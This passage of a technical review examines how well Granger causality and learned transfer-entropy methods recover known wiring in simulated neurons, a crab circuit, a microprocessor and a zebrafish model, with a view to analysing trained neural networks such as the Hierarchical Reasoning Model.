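The merged graph recovers 8 of the 11 real connections, so "most" is accurate, but the other half of its 16 links match no real connection. Picking 16 of the 30 pairs at random would find 5.9 real connections on average, and 8 or more about 11 per cent of the time. If the two links from the inhibitory unit to the sensorimotor units count as real, as Asadpour and Wong-Lin treat them, the graph recovers 10 of 13, and random picking would find at least that many about 3 per cent of the time.

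Merging the graphs contributed little. The decision-aligned graph for correct trials already had seven real connections and six false ones, and the other graphs added one real connection and two false ones. Because a union keeps every connection, adding a graph can never reduce the number of false ones.

### Why half the links were false

Asadpour and Wong-Lin say that the spurious links were mainly indirect, and the equations support this. All eight spurious links follow a real route through other units. For example, the right sensorimotor unit influences the uncertainty unit, but only through the inhibitory unit. *Evaluation of Granger causality measures for constructing networks from multivariate time series* (2019) describes the same kind of indirect link.

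The motor units send nothing back to the other four, and the analysis correctly reported no links in that direction. If the eight false links had fallen at random among the 19 unconnected pairs, the chance of none falling on those backward pairs would have been only about 0.2 per cent. The merged graph is therefore a much better map of which units can influence which others, directly or indirectly, than of which units are directly connected. One reason for caution is that the motor units are silent for most of a trial, so their activity had little chance to predict that of the other units.

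Conditional Granger causality is supposed to remove indirect links when every unit is recorded, but it did not do so here. The smoothing may be partly responsible. Atiya and colleagues ran their simulation in 0.5 ms steps, so a signal can pass through several units between two values recorded 5 ms apart. Neighbouring smoothed values also share nine-tenths of their raw data. Cekic, Grandjean and Renaud (2017) warn in *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* that bandpass filtering, a related kind of preprocessing, can severely confound Granger analysis by introducing correlations over time.

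The external signal may also explain the four reported links from the inhibitory and uncertainty units to the motor units, all of which are false. At the moment of decision, the signal silences the inhibitory and uncertainty units and releases the motor units. Aligning trials to the decision puts this switch at the same point in every trial, so a change in the inhibitory and uncertainty units goes with a change in the motor units.

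Asadpour and Wong-Lin attribute the missing links to low neural activity. Redundancy could also explain two of the three, which run from the sensorimotor units to the inhibitory unit. The inhibitory unit integrates the sum of the two sensorimotor units' activity, and its equation contains no noise of its own. Its recent values therefore determine that sum, and subtracting one sensorimotor unit's activity gives the other's. Leaving either sensorimotor unit out of the regression then removes little information, although both connections are real.

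More data would not have solved these problems. Asadpour and Wong-Lin report that adding trials did not change the results. If 2,000 trials split evenly between correct and error choices, each 100 ms window still provides around 20,000 values per unit, enough for a strength of 0.05 to pass the F-test easily. The false-discovery correction protects against chance findings but does not address errors from a regression that misdescribes the system.

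### Alignment, outcome and the choice of window

Much of the difference between the two alignments comes from the timing of the external signal. The stimulus-aligned data end at the fastest decision time, before the motor units become active, so the four connections involving motor units could not appear. The decision-aligned data include the start of those units' activity. Researchers studying an unfamiliar network would need to know when each part is active to interpret a missing connection.

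Trials also differ in speed and strength, and this variation can produce false connections in a Granger analysis. *Robust point-process Granger causality analysis in presence of exogenous temporal modulations* describes a simulation of two independent units whose activity rises and falls at around the same time. The height of the response varied from trial to trial, by the same factor in both units. A Granger method that accounted for the average response still reported connections between them. Something similar could happen in the decision network, where a fast or slow trial affects several units at once.

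Asadpour and Wong-Lin see the difference between the correct and error graphs as a reason to examine both outcomes. The wiring is the same in both, but how strongly each unit responds can differ, because the sensorimotor units have curved response functions and one ends up active and the other silent. Splitting the trials by outcome therefore makes sense in a network with two choice states, since a single linear regression would average over both.

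The network's symmetry allows a further check, which Asadpour and Wong-Lin do not report. At 0 per cent evidence, the label "correct" is arbitrary, so error trials should mirror correct ones, and at 3.2 per cent they should still come close. The inhibitory and uncertainty units favour neither side, so the links between them should be about equally strong in correct and error trials. Yet the reported strength is below 0.5 in correct trials and about 1.9 in error trials. Asadpour and Wong-Lin explain the gap by noting that uncertainty leads to more errors, but this cannot produce a difference at 0 per cent, and a fourfold difference at 3.2 per cent would be surprising.

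The decision-aligned graphs fail the same check. Swapping left and right in the five side-specific links from correct trials should give the corresponding links for error trials, but only one of the five mirrored links appears there. Sampling noise is an unlikely cause, since additional trials did not change the results. The differences between correct and error trials may therefore reflect the analysis more than how the network makes correct and wrong decisions.

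If the 2024 simulations kept the 2019 timings, the external signal held the uncertainty unit silent for the first 80 ms of the stimulus-aligned window (420 to 520 ms). One set of coefficients then had to describe both a silent period and a sudden start, a change that short windows are meant to avoid. The inhibitory unit always becomes active 100 ms before the uncertainty unit, so its activity could help predict that start even if the two units were not connected.

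Windows shorter than 75 ms did not give a usable matrix for the regression, and longer ones did not reveal the stimulus-aligned links. Cekic and colleagues note that short windows follow changes more closely but make the coefficients less certain, and that the choice of length and overlap remains partly subjective. Asadpour and Wong-Lin based their range on preliminary experiments and earlier literature. Because they knew the wiring, they could also see which settings produced real connections. A stricter test would choose the settings on one group of networks and apply them unchanged to networks with different wiring.

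### The case for using it anyway

Asadpour and Wong-Lin argue that the method, as an independent check, would be unaffected by a network's internal biases. The regressions are independent in this sense because they use only recorded activity and never the weights, so an analyst could apply them to saved recordings from a system that is no longer available. But sorting and aligning the trials required knowing which units determined the choice and at what threshold.

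They also describe Granger causality as computationally efficient and more sensitive and specific than transfer entropy or partial directed coherence, a related frequency-based measure. They did not test either alternative on the network, and instead cite the review by Cekic and colleagues. The 2017 version of that review does not compare the methods' sensitivity or specificity.

The same group later tested dynamic causal modelling, which fits explicit models of a circuit to recorded signals and compares how well they explain the data (Asadpour, Azimi and Wong-Lin, 2026, *Limitations of Variational Laplace-Based Dynamic Causal Modelling for Multistable Cortical Circuits*). They simulated three circuits, one with two stable states, one with coexisting oscillations and one with chaotic activity. The method selected the correct architecture every time but misestimated the connection strengths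 so badly that the reconstructed circuits behaved differently from the originals. This result does not show which of the two methods is better, because the circuits differed from the one in the Granger analysis and choosing among candidate architectures is easier than finding links among all possible pairs.

Six units are also too few to show how the error rate would change with size. The merged graph contained 8 of the 11 real connections, but it also reported connections between 8 of the 19 unconnected pairs. If the same rates held in a network of 100 units with 5 per cent of its 9,900 ordered pairs connected, the analysis would find 360 of the 495 real connections and report 3,960 false ones, so only one reported link in twelve would be real. The rates could be better or worse in practice, but if they stay the same, false links make up a larger share of the reported links as connections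 become sparser. A dense layer has no absent connections to report falsely, so it is more useful there to measure how strong each connection is, which a count of hits and misses does not do.

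## Other tests on systems whose wiring is known

Peculiarities of the decision network, such as an external signal that switched its units on and off, may explain some of its false links. Other researchers who also knew the connections in advance have tried Granger causality on simulated neurons, a living circuit in crabs and a computer chip. Some recovered the wiring almost perfectly, while others found the same false link in every recording.

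### Systems where the analysis recovered the connections

The easiest test uses data that the regression can describe exactly, so a correct result mainly confirms that the software works. *Granger Causal Connectivity Analysis* (Seth, 2011), the manual of a free software package, analyses five artificial time series in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus noise. The package linked 5 of the 20 ordered pairs, and these matched the real connections. One series failed one of the package's two stationarity tests, so a mild violation of the stationarity assumption need not spoil the result.

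Spiking neurons are much further from that form. In the integrate-and-fire model, a neuron's voltage changes smoothly as input arrives until it reaches a threshold. The neuron then emits a spike and its voltage drops to a reset value. In *Granger Causality Network Reconstruction of Conductance-Based Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Systems*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2014) simulated networks of such neurons and applied the conditional test to their voltages. With two or three neurons, the inferred wiring matched the real wiring over a wide range of inputs, which produced firing that ranged from irregular to almost periodic. The researchers attribute the exceptions to too little data.

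They then simulated 100 randomly connected excitatory neurons and ranked the Granger values of all 9,900 ordered pairs. The values fell into two groups with a gap between them, and a threshold placed in the gap reproduced the wiring exactly, so size alone does not make the method fail. At the decision network's error rates, a sparse network of this size would have produced eleven false links for every real one.

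Zhou and colleagues also worked out why a linear test succeeds on these neurons. A regression of a neuron's voltage on its own past leaves an error at every moment. The error is small while the voltage drifts and very large at a spike, because of the sudden reset. The series of errors is therefore close to a list of spike times. If neuron 1 connects to neuron 2, each spike in neuron 1 shifts the voltage of neuron 2 a moment later. For a weak connection, the shift is proportional to the coupling strength S, and so is the correlation r(k) between the errors of neuron 1 and those of neuron 2 k steps later. The Granger value is approximately the sum of the squared correlations:

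F(1→2) ≈ r(1)² + r(2)² + … + r(p)², which is proportional to S²

The simulations confirmed this quadratic relation. The relation also agrees with the formula for two linear units, where F is close to c²·v/s² when the weight c is small.

A simpler method failed on the same data. When Zhou and colleagues averaged each neuron's voltage around the other's spikes, the averages suggested connections in both directions, although only neuron 1 connected to neuron 2. Each neuron's voltage correlates with its own recent values, so neuron 1's later voltage still correlated with the earlier voltage that had affected neuron 2. Using the regression errors instead of the voltages removes this correlation and the false reverse connection.

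The gap probably arose because every connection in the simulation had the same strength, which gave all the real connections fairly similar Granger values. When Zhou and colleagues made 20 of the 100 neurons inhibitory and gave them a different coupling strength, the gap disappeared, although accuracy remained very high. A trained network has weights of many sizes, and halving a weak weight reduces F to a quarter. Its Granger values should therefore be spread continuously, with the weakest connections indistinguishable from chance findings.

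The random input mattered even more. Each simulated neuron received an independent stream of random spikes with the same average rate and strength as the others. This gave each neuron its own variation and kept the noise comparable across receiving neurons. Zhou and colleagues also gave two neurons partly shared input. As the shared portion grew, the Granger value in the real direction stood out less from the value in the false direction, and the reconstruction eventually failed.

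Dense wiring also lowered the accuracy, perhaps because the effect of one connection is hard to distinguish from those of many others. When the neurons fired nearly together, the method worked once the voltages were sampled more often, but Zhou and colleagues expect it to fail when neurons fire in exact synchrony.

Zhou and colleagues divided 15 neurons into three groups, averaged the voltage within each and still correctly recovered the connections between groups. Pelle, Piermaria and colleagues (2026), in *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate*, started at this coarser level, using neural mass models, which describe a whole brain region with a few equations. They gave each region its own rhythm (theta, alpha, beta and gamma, from slowest to fastest).

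One experiment used 20 simulations of seven regions linked by excitatory connections and tested all 42 ordered pairs. With a false-discovery correction, the conditional test detected the real connections in almost every run and produced only a few false ones. A stricter correction removed some of the false connections but also some real ones. Without conditioning, the test produced many false connections.

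In a smaller experiment, Pelle and colleagues had an alpha region drive a theta region and a beta region that were not connected to each other, and raised the strength of both connections from 20 to 120. The unconditional test produced a false link from theta to beta once the strength reached 40, while the conditional test did so only at 100. One likely reason is that a linear regression can subtract only the linear part of the shared influence, so some of a strong enough driver's influence remains in both regions.

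The systems closest to trained networks are the controllers in Seth's (2005) *Causal connectivity of evolved neural networks during behavior*. An optimisation procedure had shaped these small networks to keep a simulated head and eye on a target. Seth varied the structure of the environment and compared the resulting Granger networks. Controllers with richer adaptive behaviour had more links and a stronger flow from sensory inputs to motor outputs than those with simpler behaviour. Analysis of the intact network could also predict how an ablation, which neuroscientists call a lesion, would affect its function. Predicting the effect of removing a part is a different standard of success from Zhou's, which is whether the analysis identifies direct connections between parts.

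### Links without a connection

The pyloric circuit is a small group of neurons in the crab that produces a rhythm in three phases. Two PD neurons fire first, then the single LP neuron, then five PY neurons, and the cycle repeats. A pacemaker neuron coupled to the PD neurons drives the rhythm. Every chemical synapse in the circuit is inhibitory, and the other neurons fire on the rebound when inhibition eases. Biologists have mapped the circuit and know that the PY neurons have no synapse onto the PD neurons.

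Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011), in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, analysed 3 to 10 seconds of activity from each of four crabs. In all four, they found the real connections from PD to LP and from LP to PY, as well as a link from PY to PD. The PY neurons can influence the PD neurons indirectly through LP, but the regressions used only the previous 400 milliseconds of activity, which Kispersky and colleagues considered too short for that route to show up.

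They attribute the false link to the rhythm. PY always fires shortly before PD, so its activity helps to predict the next PD burst, even though the pacemaker would have produced that burst anyway. To test this explanation, they simulated three neurons with the same pattern of connections but irregular firing. The false link was no longer significant (Granger value 0.001, p = 0.33). Four of the five real connections were significant, and the fifth narrowly missed (p = 0.06).

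They also examined 84 simulated pyloric networks, none of which had a synapse from PY to PD. The average Granger value for that pair was 0.22 in the 29 networks with a normal rhythm and 0.15 in the 55 with an abnormal one. This supports the explanation only in part, because the false link in the abnormal networks was still considerable compared with typical values of around 0.2 in the crab recordings.

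Using a longer history would have created the opposite problem. When a regression covers a whole cycle, a neuron's own past predicts its next burst so accurately that other neurons can't add much, and real connections disappear from the results too. The problem is more severe in deterministic systems, where a unit's own history can predict its activity so completely that including its causes doesn't improve the prediction.

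Some of Zhou's neurons fired almost periodically without causing such errors. Each of those neurons had its own random input, so its timing could vary independently, whereas the pacemaker holds the crab's neurons in a fixed order. This difference may explain the result, in which case the risk of error comes from a shared rhythm rather than from regular firing itself.

A computer chip provides a test without biological noise. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. The simulation reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors. The simulated chip started up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with nobody playing.

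For the Granger analysis, they added up the switching of transistors within five regions and smoothed the totals, which imitates an electrode that picks up many neurons at once. Two regions belonged to the decoder, which turns instructions into control signals. The others contained the status bits, the registers, which hold data, and parts of the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. The conditional test gave a mixture of correct and incorrect results:

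| Result | Agrees with the chip's design? |
|---|---|
| The decoder influences the status bits | Yes |
| The decoder influences the registers | Yes |
| The registers influence the accumulator | Yes |
| The two parts of the decoder communicate (Donkey Kong) | No, they work independently |
| The accumulator does not influence the registers (Pitfall) | No, it does |

Jonas and Kording concluded that the analysis gave some high-level insight but little understanding of how the processor works. They did not count hits and misses over all 20 ordered pairs, so one cannot compare the error rate on the chip with those on the other systems.

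The chip is deterministic, yet the analysis returned ordinary finite values, probably because of the summing and smoothing. Five totals preserve very little of the state of 3,510 transistors, so they do not fully determine their own next values. The lost detail acts as noise, which gives the regressions errors to compare. Losing that detail can also hide shared causes. For example, both parts of the decoder respond to the same stream of instructions, which may be why one appeared to influence the other.

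Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* summarises work by Das and Fiete (2020) on inferring connections from activity. In strongly recurrent networks, where the activities of different units are highly correlated, such methods tend to report connections that do not exist. Recording every unit does not prevent these errors if the statistical model differs from the network's real dynamics. A mismatched model leaves some of the correlation unexplained by the true connections, and the method reports extra connections to account for it.

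Fiete Lab's note on the published paper, *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution*, adds that the bias persists however much data one collects. Consistent with this, the decision network's false links persisted despite a complete recording and additional trials.

As a remedy, Das and Fiete suggest briefly suppressing the network with a simple input and recording its activity soon afterwards, while it is far from equilibrium. This is still an intervention, but a crude one that does not require perturbing each unit separately. Recording the early passes of a looped model may give similar data without any suppression, because those passes could start far from the state the model eventually approaches, but the laboratory's notes do not cover such models.

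### Granger values and the strength of connections

After finding the false link in the crab, Kispersky and colleagues tried the method on pairs of noise signals in which the second followed the first by 200 milliseconds. If the random steps behind the two signals have correlation c, knowing the first reduces the error variance for the second from 1 to 1 − c², so the expected Granger value is

F = −ln(1 − c²)

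This gives 0.04 for a correlation of 0.2 and 1.02 for 0.8. The measured values were about 0.1 and 1.06. Two unrelated signals gave 0.05, so most of the excess at the lower correlation comes from the upward bias that any short recording creates. In this simple case, a stronger relation clearly produces a higher value.

The relation was weak or absent in the 84 simulated pyloric networks. Kispersky and colleagues compared strength with Granger value for each of the five real synapses, and differences in strength accounted for between 0 and 5 per cent of the variation in Granger values. The sample was less varied than its size suggests, because it consisted of 12 networks each run at seven temperatures, but a strong relation should still have been visible.

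Their explanation is that the Granger value combines the strength of the synapse with the responsiveness of the receiving neuron. A strong synapse onto a less responsive neuron can have the same effect on firing as a weak synapse onto a more responsive one. Srinivasan and Stevens (2011), in *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, connect this result with the robustness of brain circuits, which keep working when their properties change considerably. If a change in one part compensates for a change in another, activity can stay the same while the connections differ, so their strengths can't be inferred from activity alone. In artificial networks the compensation can be exact, because rescaling a unit can offset a change in its weights.

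Pelle and colleagues coupled a gamma region and a theta region in both directions, then varied one connection at a time from 20 to 120. Strengthening the gamma-to-theta connection raised its Granger value from 0.2 to 2.0 in one software package and from about 0.15 to 1 in another. The same increase in the theta-to-gamma connection had only a small effect on its value. Once that connection exceeded 60, the gamma-to-theta value also rose, although the gamma-to-theta connection had not changed. Pelle and colleagues link the asymmetry to the speed of the rhythms, because the test responds mainly to rapid changes in a signal.

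They also varied the source region's activity by raising its average external input from 0 to 3,500 while holding both connections at 80. Its Granger value was very small at first, increased gradually and then fell abruptly to zero. The region was almost silent at low input and saturated, or at its maximum activity, at high input. In both states its output is nearly constant, and a constant signal cannot improve a prediction. In the formula c²·v/s², the source's variation v falls to nearly zero while the weight c stays the same.

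Granger analysis could miss units in a deep network in the same way. If a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs, stays at zero throughout the recording, the analysis will detect no influence from it, however large its outgoing weights are. A wider range of inputs may activate the unit and make its influence detectable. A missing link therefore needs a second check of whether the source varied at all.

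Inhibition had a stronger effect than excitation in Pelle and colleagues' models. When they repeated the seven-region experiment with six inhibitory connections among the excitatory ones, the conditional test found all six in every run but sometimes missed excitatory connections. In networks of four regions, the test also overestimated the inhibitory share of the total influence. Pelle and colleagues suggest that inhibition may be particularly good at transmitting rhythms, and warn that their results depend on how they built the models.

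The asymmetry does not seem to come from the test itself. In Kispersky's ring of three irregularly firing neurons, replacing inhibition with excitation left the Granger values between 0.011 and 0.017. The formula for two linear units explains why, since c² is the same for a positive and a negative weight, so F cannot distinguish the two. The regression coefficients behind F have signs, so an analyst who needs to know whether a source excites or inhibits its target should look at those.

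### Effect or mechanism

Defenders of Granger causality respond to such results by saying that the method measures effects in ongoing activity, not the mechanism that produces them. Pelle and colleagues accept this view, which Barrett and Barnett set out in 2013, and did not expect Granger values to be proportional to connection strengths. They recommend dynamic causal modelling for identifying the mechanism, but that method badly misestimated connection strengths when Asadpour and colleagues tried it on multistable circuits.

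The reply works well for saturation, because a saturated region does not affect the moment-to-moment activity of its target. A value of zero therefore correctly describes the effect, even though the connection is intact. The reply also works for the 84 pyloric networks, because the responsiveness of the receiving neuron is part of the effect. Kispersky and colleagues say much the same, and object only to drawing conclusions about synapses from the values.

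On this view, one of the two errors on the chip, the missing link from the accumulator to the registers, may not be an error either. All three games run on the same wiring but may use it differently, and little may have passed along that route while Pitfall was starting up. Jonas and Kording compared the result with the chip's design, which shows what the parts can do but not what they did during the recording.

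The false link in the crab is harder to defend. If the pacemaker produces the PD burst regardless of what the PY neurons do, then PY activity helps predict the burst but has no effect on it in the ordinary sense. The defence counts this improvement in prediction as an "effect", which makes every correctly calculated Granger value true by definition. The link is still false for anyone who wants to know what would change if a unit behaved differently.

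Interventions can settle the matter, so Seth's lesion result is important. It shows that a Granger analysis can sometimes predict effects in the ordinary sense. Removing a unit from a program is easy, so prediction would save work mainly when there are too many combinations of units to test one by one.

Lesions do not explain a mechanism by themselves either. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. These lesions correctly identified which transistors each game needed to start, but not what those transistors do. The 385 perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need and another did not, so it would be misleading to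 call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

Jonas and Kording did not check their Granger links against the effects of disabling whole regions. That experiment would have tested the defenders' position on a deterministic system by showing whether a reported influence between two regions corresponds to a real effect.

### Which features predict success

Independent variation in each unit is the best-supported condition for success, because two groups changed it deliberately and the results changed. When Zhou and colleagues made the random inputs more alike, the method gradually failed. When Kispersky and colleagues replaced a shared rhythm with irregular firing, the false link disappeared. Comparing different systems gives weaker evidence, because systems such as a crab and a chip differ in many other ways.

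The source must also vary within the recording, as the saturation experiment shows. Sparse wiring helps too. To compare connection strengths, not just detect connections, an analyst needs receivers with similar noise and responsiveness. Zhou's simulated neurons met this condition, but the pyloric models did not.

Nonlinearity does not reliably predict when these tests fail. A linear test recovered the wiring of Zhou's neurons, even though they have a sharp threshold and a sudden reset. Smoothing does not always make the tests fail either. Kispersky and colleagues smoothed the spikes of their irregular neurons before the analysis and still found most of the connections. Smoothing may therefore do serious harm only when signals cross several units within the smoothed interval, as in the decision network.

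By these criteria, a trained deep network is a difficult case because it has dense layers, shared input and no noise, although an experimenter can record it completely. None of the systems tested here has all of these properties. Zhou's neurons had plenty of independent noise, and Jonas and Kording reduced their noise-free chip to five smoothed signals before the analysis.

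## Recovering nonlinear and hierarchical structure

A linear test worked on Zhou's neurons because each spike shifted the receiving voltage in a consistent direction. Some nonlinear connections have effects with no consistent direction, and a linear test misses them however long the recording is. Trained networks contain many such connections because attention and gated units multiply one signal by another.

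### What a linear test misses

Take a signal x with mean 0 and variance 1, and a gate z that is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Both are fresh draws at every step, and

y(t+1) = z(t)·x(t)

The best linear forecast of y is half of x. It lowers the error variance from 0.5 to 0.25, which gives x a Granger value of ln 2. The gate has a Granger value of zero because y averages zero whether the gate is open or closed. A linear test would therefore detect x but miss the gate, even though forcing the gate open would change y at half of all steps.

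Exclusive-or dependence is harder still to detect. Let A and B be independent fair random bits, and let C(t+1) be 1 if exactly one of A(t) and B(t) is 1. Neither source alone helps predict C, so even a nonlinear test misses the dependence if it considers one source at a time. A linear regression on both sources also misses it. Only a nonlinear test of A that conditions on B recovers the full bit. Information theorists call information that sources provide only jointly synergy, and researchers have also measured it in language models.

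### One predictor network per target

Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series*, replace the linear regression with a small neural network. Each target series i gets its own network gᵢ, which predicts the next value from the last few values of every series. Training minimises

Σₜ ( xᵢ(t) − gᵢ(past of all series) )² + λ·Σⱼ ‖Wⱼ‖

Here Wⱼ collects all the first-layer weights on the past of series j, and ‖Wⱼ‖ is its length. The penalty shrinks each group of weights as a whole. Because it uses the length and not the squared length, its pull toward zero stays constant as a group gets smaller, so training can set a useless group to exactly zero. When Wⱼ is zero, series j cannot affect the prediction of series i, and the analyst records no link from j to i. A larger λ removes more links. One variant also penalises older lags more heavily, so that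 training selects how far back each influence reaches.

Tank and colleagues use a separate network for each target because a shared hidden layer mixes the inputs, so its weights would not easily show that input j affects one target but not another. Nonzero weights do not prove influence, since their effects could cancel out, but the penalty discourages such cancellation.

They tested the method on the Lorenz-96 system, a simplified climate model in which each variable changes according to products of its neighbours, and a forcing constant controls how chaotic the system is. The table gives the average accuracy over five simulations. Accuracy here is the chance that a real connection ranks above an absent one, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

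| Forcing | Time points | Feedforward network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 95.7 | 76.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 99.1 | 90.0 |
| 40 | 500 | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 92.0 | 96.25 |

Doubling the data helped in every case, most of all for the recurrent version. The Lorenz equations contain no noise, but the predictors had only ten hidden units, and the feedforward version used only five lags, so the predictors' own error probably acted as noise.

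The scores also come from trying a range of λ. An analyst with an unfamiliar network has to pick one value, and a ranking score does not show how many false links that choice would produce.

Sultan and Ombao object that training one network per target requires too much computation as the number of series grows. They train a single network to predict all series, randomly hiding some inputs during training, and then check whether hiding one source worsens the prediction of a target. On three-variable systems with 1,000 time points, this method ranked the connections perfectly when one series drove two others and when two drove a third. It was less reliable for a chain, scoring 0.88 on average with a standard deviation of 0.18 over only three datasets.

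For a deep network with a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, Tank's feedforward design with five lags and ten hidden units needs about 328 million first-layer weights in total, which is small by current standards. The sparsity penalty is a bigger concern than the size. It would produce a sparse graph even for a dense layer, and that graph would show which inputs are most useful for prediction rather than which connections exist.

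### Learned estimates of transfer entropy

Transfer entropy can in theory detect both the gate and the exclusive-or, but counting how often each combination of values occurs soon becomes impossible as the number of units grows. With only two bins per unit, 36 units have about 69 billion joint states, most of which no recording would contain. According to *Embedded Polygon Symbolic Transfer Entropy (EPSTE)* (2026), the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with dimension. Too few samples tend to produce false links rather than hide real ones. *Transfer entropy for finite data* (2025) finds that standard estimates are rarely zero even for unrelated series, and are far too high when the counts are sparse.

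Learned estimators replace counting with prediction. Murphy, Yin and Bassett (2024), in *Which bits went where?*, write transfer entropy as the difference between two amounts of mutual information:

T(X→Y) = I(past of X and Y; future of Y) − I(past of Y; future of Y)

To estimate each term, the method trains one network to encode the past and another to encode the future. The networks are given a past with its true future and with futures taken from other moments, and are trained to match the correct pair. The better they do this, the more information the past must contain about the future. The method also limits how much information may pass from each source at each time step, and varies the limit during training to find where the useful bits come from. On 10,000 steps of an exclusive-or network, it found one bit of transfer and traced it to two bits, one in each source.

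In this approach, the batch size limits how large each term can be. Murphy and colleagues used batches of 128, so the limit was 7 bits, the information needed to pick the right future out of 128. If Y's past is enough to pick out its future, both terms reach the limit and their difference is zero, even when X matters. Hidden states that change only slightly from pass to pass could easily produce this false zero. Doubling the batch raises the limit by only one bit. *TENDE* (2025) estimates the same quantity with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data, and also identifies small samples and high dimensions as the main practical obstacles.

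Another approach is to add variables one at a time. *Empirical Discovery of Multi-Scale Transfer of Information in Dynamical Systems* (Curtis and Bollt, 2025) uses software that finds the past value that adds the most information about the target, keeps it if it is statistically significant, and repeats. A second stage removes values that later additions have made redundant. The software was tested on two chaotic systems with three variables each, where one system drives the other through a squared term. It found that connection, with a transfer entropy of 0.306, and one false link, with a value of 0.023. It would fail on exclusive-or because neither source adds information alone, so the search would stop before trying them together.

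### Accurate predictions from the wrong connections

All these methods assume that a good predictor uses the real connections. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested that assumption on a simulated zebrafish larva. In its 36-unit circuit, eight early visual units drive 24 later ones, which drive four command units for swimming and turning. A few of the later units contain an AND gate, which responds only when two particular inputs are active together. The researchers recorded 400,000 one-millisecond steps while the fish saw four motion patterns, and kept one pattern out of training.

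A language model then wrote and revised prediction programs in two separate searches of up to 500 programs each. One search had no information about the wiring. The other received a list of which connections exist, without their strengths or signs. To compare the results with the real circuit, Lueckmann and colleagues computed the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each unit on every unit one step later. The best-scoring program from each search had these errors, with activity measured on a scale from 0 to 1:

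| | Without wiring | With wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Activity, familiar patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Activity, held-out pattern | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Jacobian | 8.33 | 0.26 |

Both programs predicted familiar activity almost perfectly, but only the one with wiring information matched the circuit. The other predicted the later visual units from their own past, although in the real circuit these units have no memory and respond to the early units. This worked because the later units' activity changes so little in a millisecond that their last values are nearly as informative as their real inputs. The problem of duplicate signals therefore arose again, even though the researchers had recorded the whole system.

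Tank's penalty might not have prevented the error. A later unit's own past is a single input, while the unit has between two and seven real sources, so a method designed to select few inputs could favour the false explanation. Lueckmann and colleagues did not test such a penalty.

Choosing the program with the lowest prediction error did not help either. The 50 best programs from the search without wiring had a median error of 0.008 on the held-out pattern, far below the top-scoring program's 0.14. But their median Jacobian error was 7.58, so this better generalisation did not come with an accurate map of the connections.

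Two features of the experiment limit its conclusions. The researchers computed the Jacobian at 11 artificial states in which every unit has the same activity and the fish sees nothing. Some of the error may therefore reflect how a program behaves in states that never occur, although the failure on the held-out pattern does not depend on this choice. The second search also could not add connections that its list ruled out, so it shows that activity can reveal the strengths of known connections, a much easier task than finding the connections.

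The most useful result for artificial networks may be that when Lueckmann and colleagues ran the circuit's true equations without the visual input, the predictions were worse than assuming that activity stays the same. Likewise, if regressions on a looped model leave out the injected input, a wrong model could predict better than the right one.

### How the choice of node changes the graph

An analyst also has to decide what counts as a node, and this choice can change the measured information transfer even when the network stays the same. Murphy and colleagues extended the exclusive-or network with a fourth process, D, which copies C one step later. With C and D together as the target, the sources transfer one bit. Leaving C out raises the transfer to two bits, because D's past is a step further behind and two of its future values are now unknown.

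Averaging units can also hide a connection. In the zebrafish, the command units for turning respond to the difference between the two sides of the brain. Suppose their activity is y = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the activity of the two sides. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with equal variance, y is uncorrelated with their average, so averaging the two sides into one node would hide any linear link to turning. The multivariate Granger test avoids this problem by keeping x₁ and x₂ as separate members of one group.

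In a transformer, the graph depends even more on this choice. If each node is the complete state after a layer, the graph is a chain, because each layer receives only the state that the previous one produced. If the nodes are instead individual attention heads, each can receive information from any head in an earlier layer but from none in its own. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and each draws on its own selection of earlier positions. The architecture determines which links are possible, so a lagged test could only estimate their strengths on a given set of texts.

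Functional modules are another option for nodes. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the 0.1 per cent of neurons that responded most selectively to each of 46 tasks in six language models. Removing neurons selected for one formal reasoning task lowered accuracy on tasks in the same domain by 32.0 per cent. The drop was 16.0 per cent for physical reasoning, 3.9 times the effect on other domains, and 7.9 per cent for social reasoning. Groups like these may be more meaningful nodes than layers. But neurons in different layers are not active at the same moment, so a group that spans several layers has no single time series to put into a regression.

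### Separating fast from slow influences

Hierarchy often involves speed as well as grouping, with a slow process setting the conditions for a fast one. Curtis and Bollt look for such relations within a single recording. They divide the signal's frequencies into bands, placing the boundaries so that the values within each band are as similar as possible. They then filter the signal into one component per band, so that the components add up to the original, and estimate transfer entropy between the components over a range of lags.

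They applied this to one point of a simulated wave that transfers energy between long and short wavelengths. The strongest flow, 0.08, ran from the slowest of four components to the second fastest, with a delay of 51 samples. A flow of 0.009 ran from the second slowest to the slowest after 9 samples. The wave has no ground-truth connections to compare these links with, so the study does not establish an error rate.

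The filters operate on the frequencies of the whole recording, so each filtered value depends on raw values before and after it. The "past" of a slow component therefore contains some information from the future, which could create a false link from slow to fast. The method also needs far more values than the passes of a looped model supply; Curtis and Bollt had about 1,000.

### A planner and a worker

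The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has two speeds in its design, which makes it an obvious candidate for this kind of analysis. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe a network with a slow module H for abstract planning and a fast module L for detailed computation:

z_L(i) = f_L( z_L(i−1), z_H(i−1), x )

z_H(i) = f_H( z_H(i−1), z_L(i) ) at every T-th step, and z_H(i−1) otherwise

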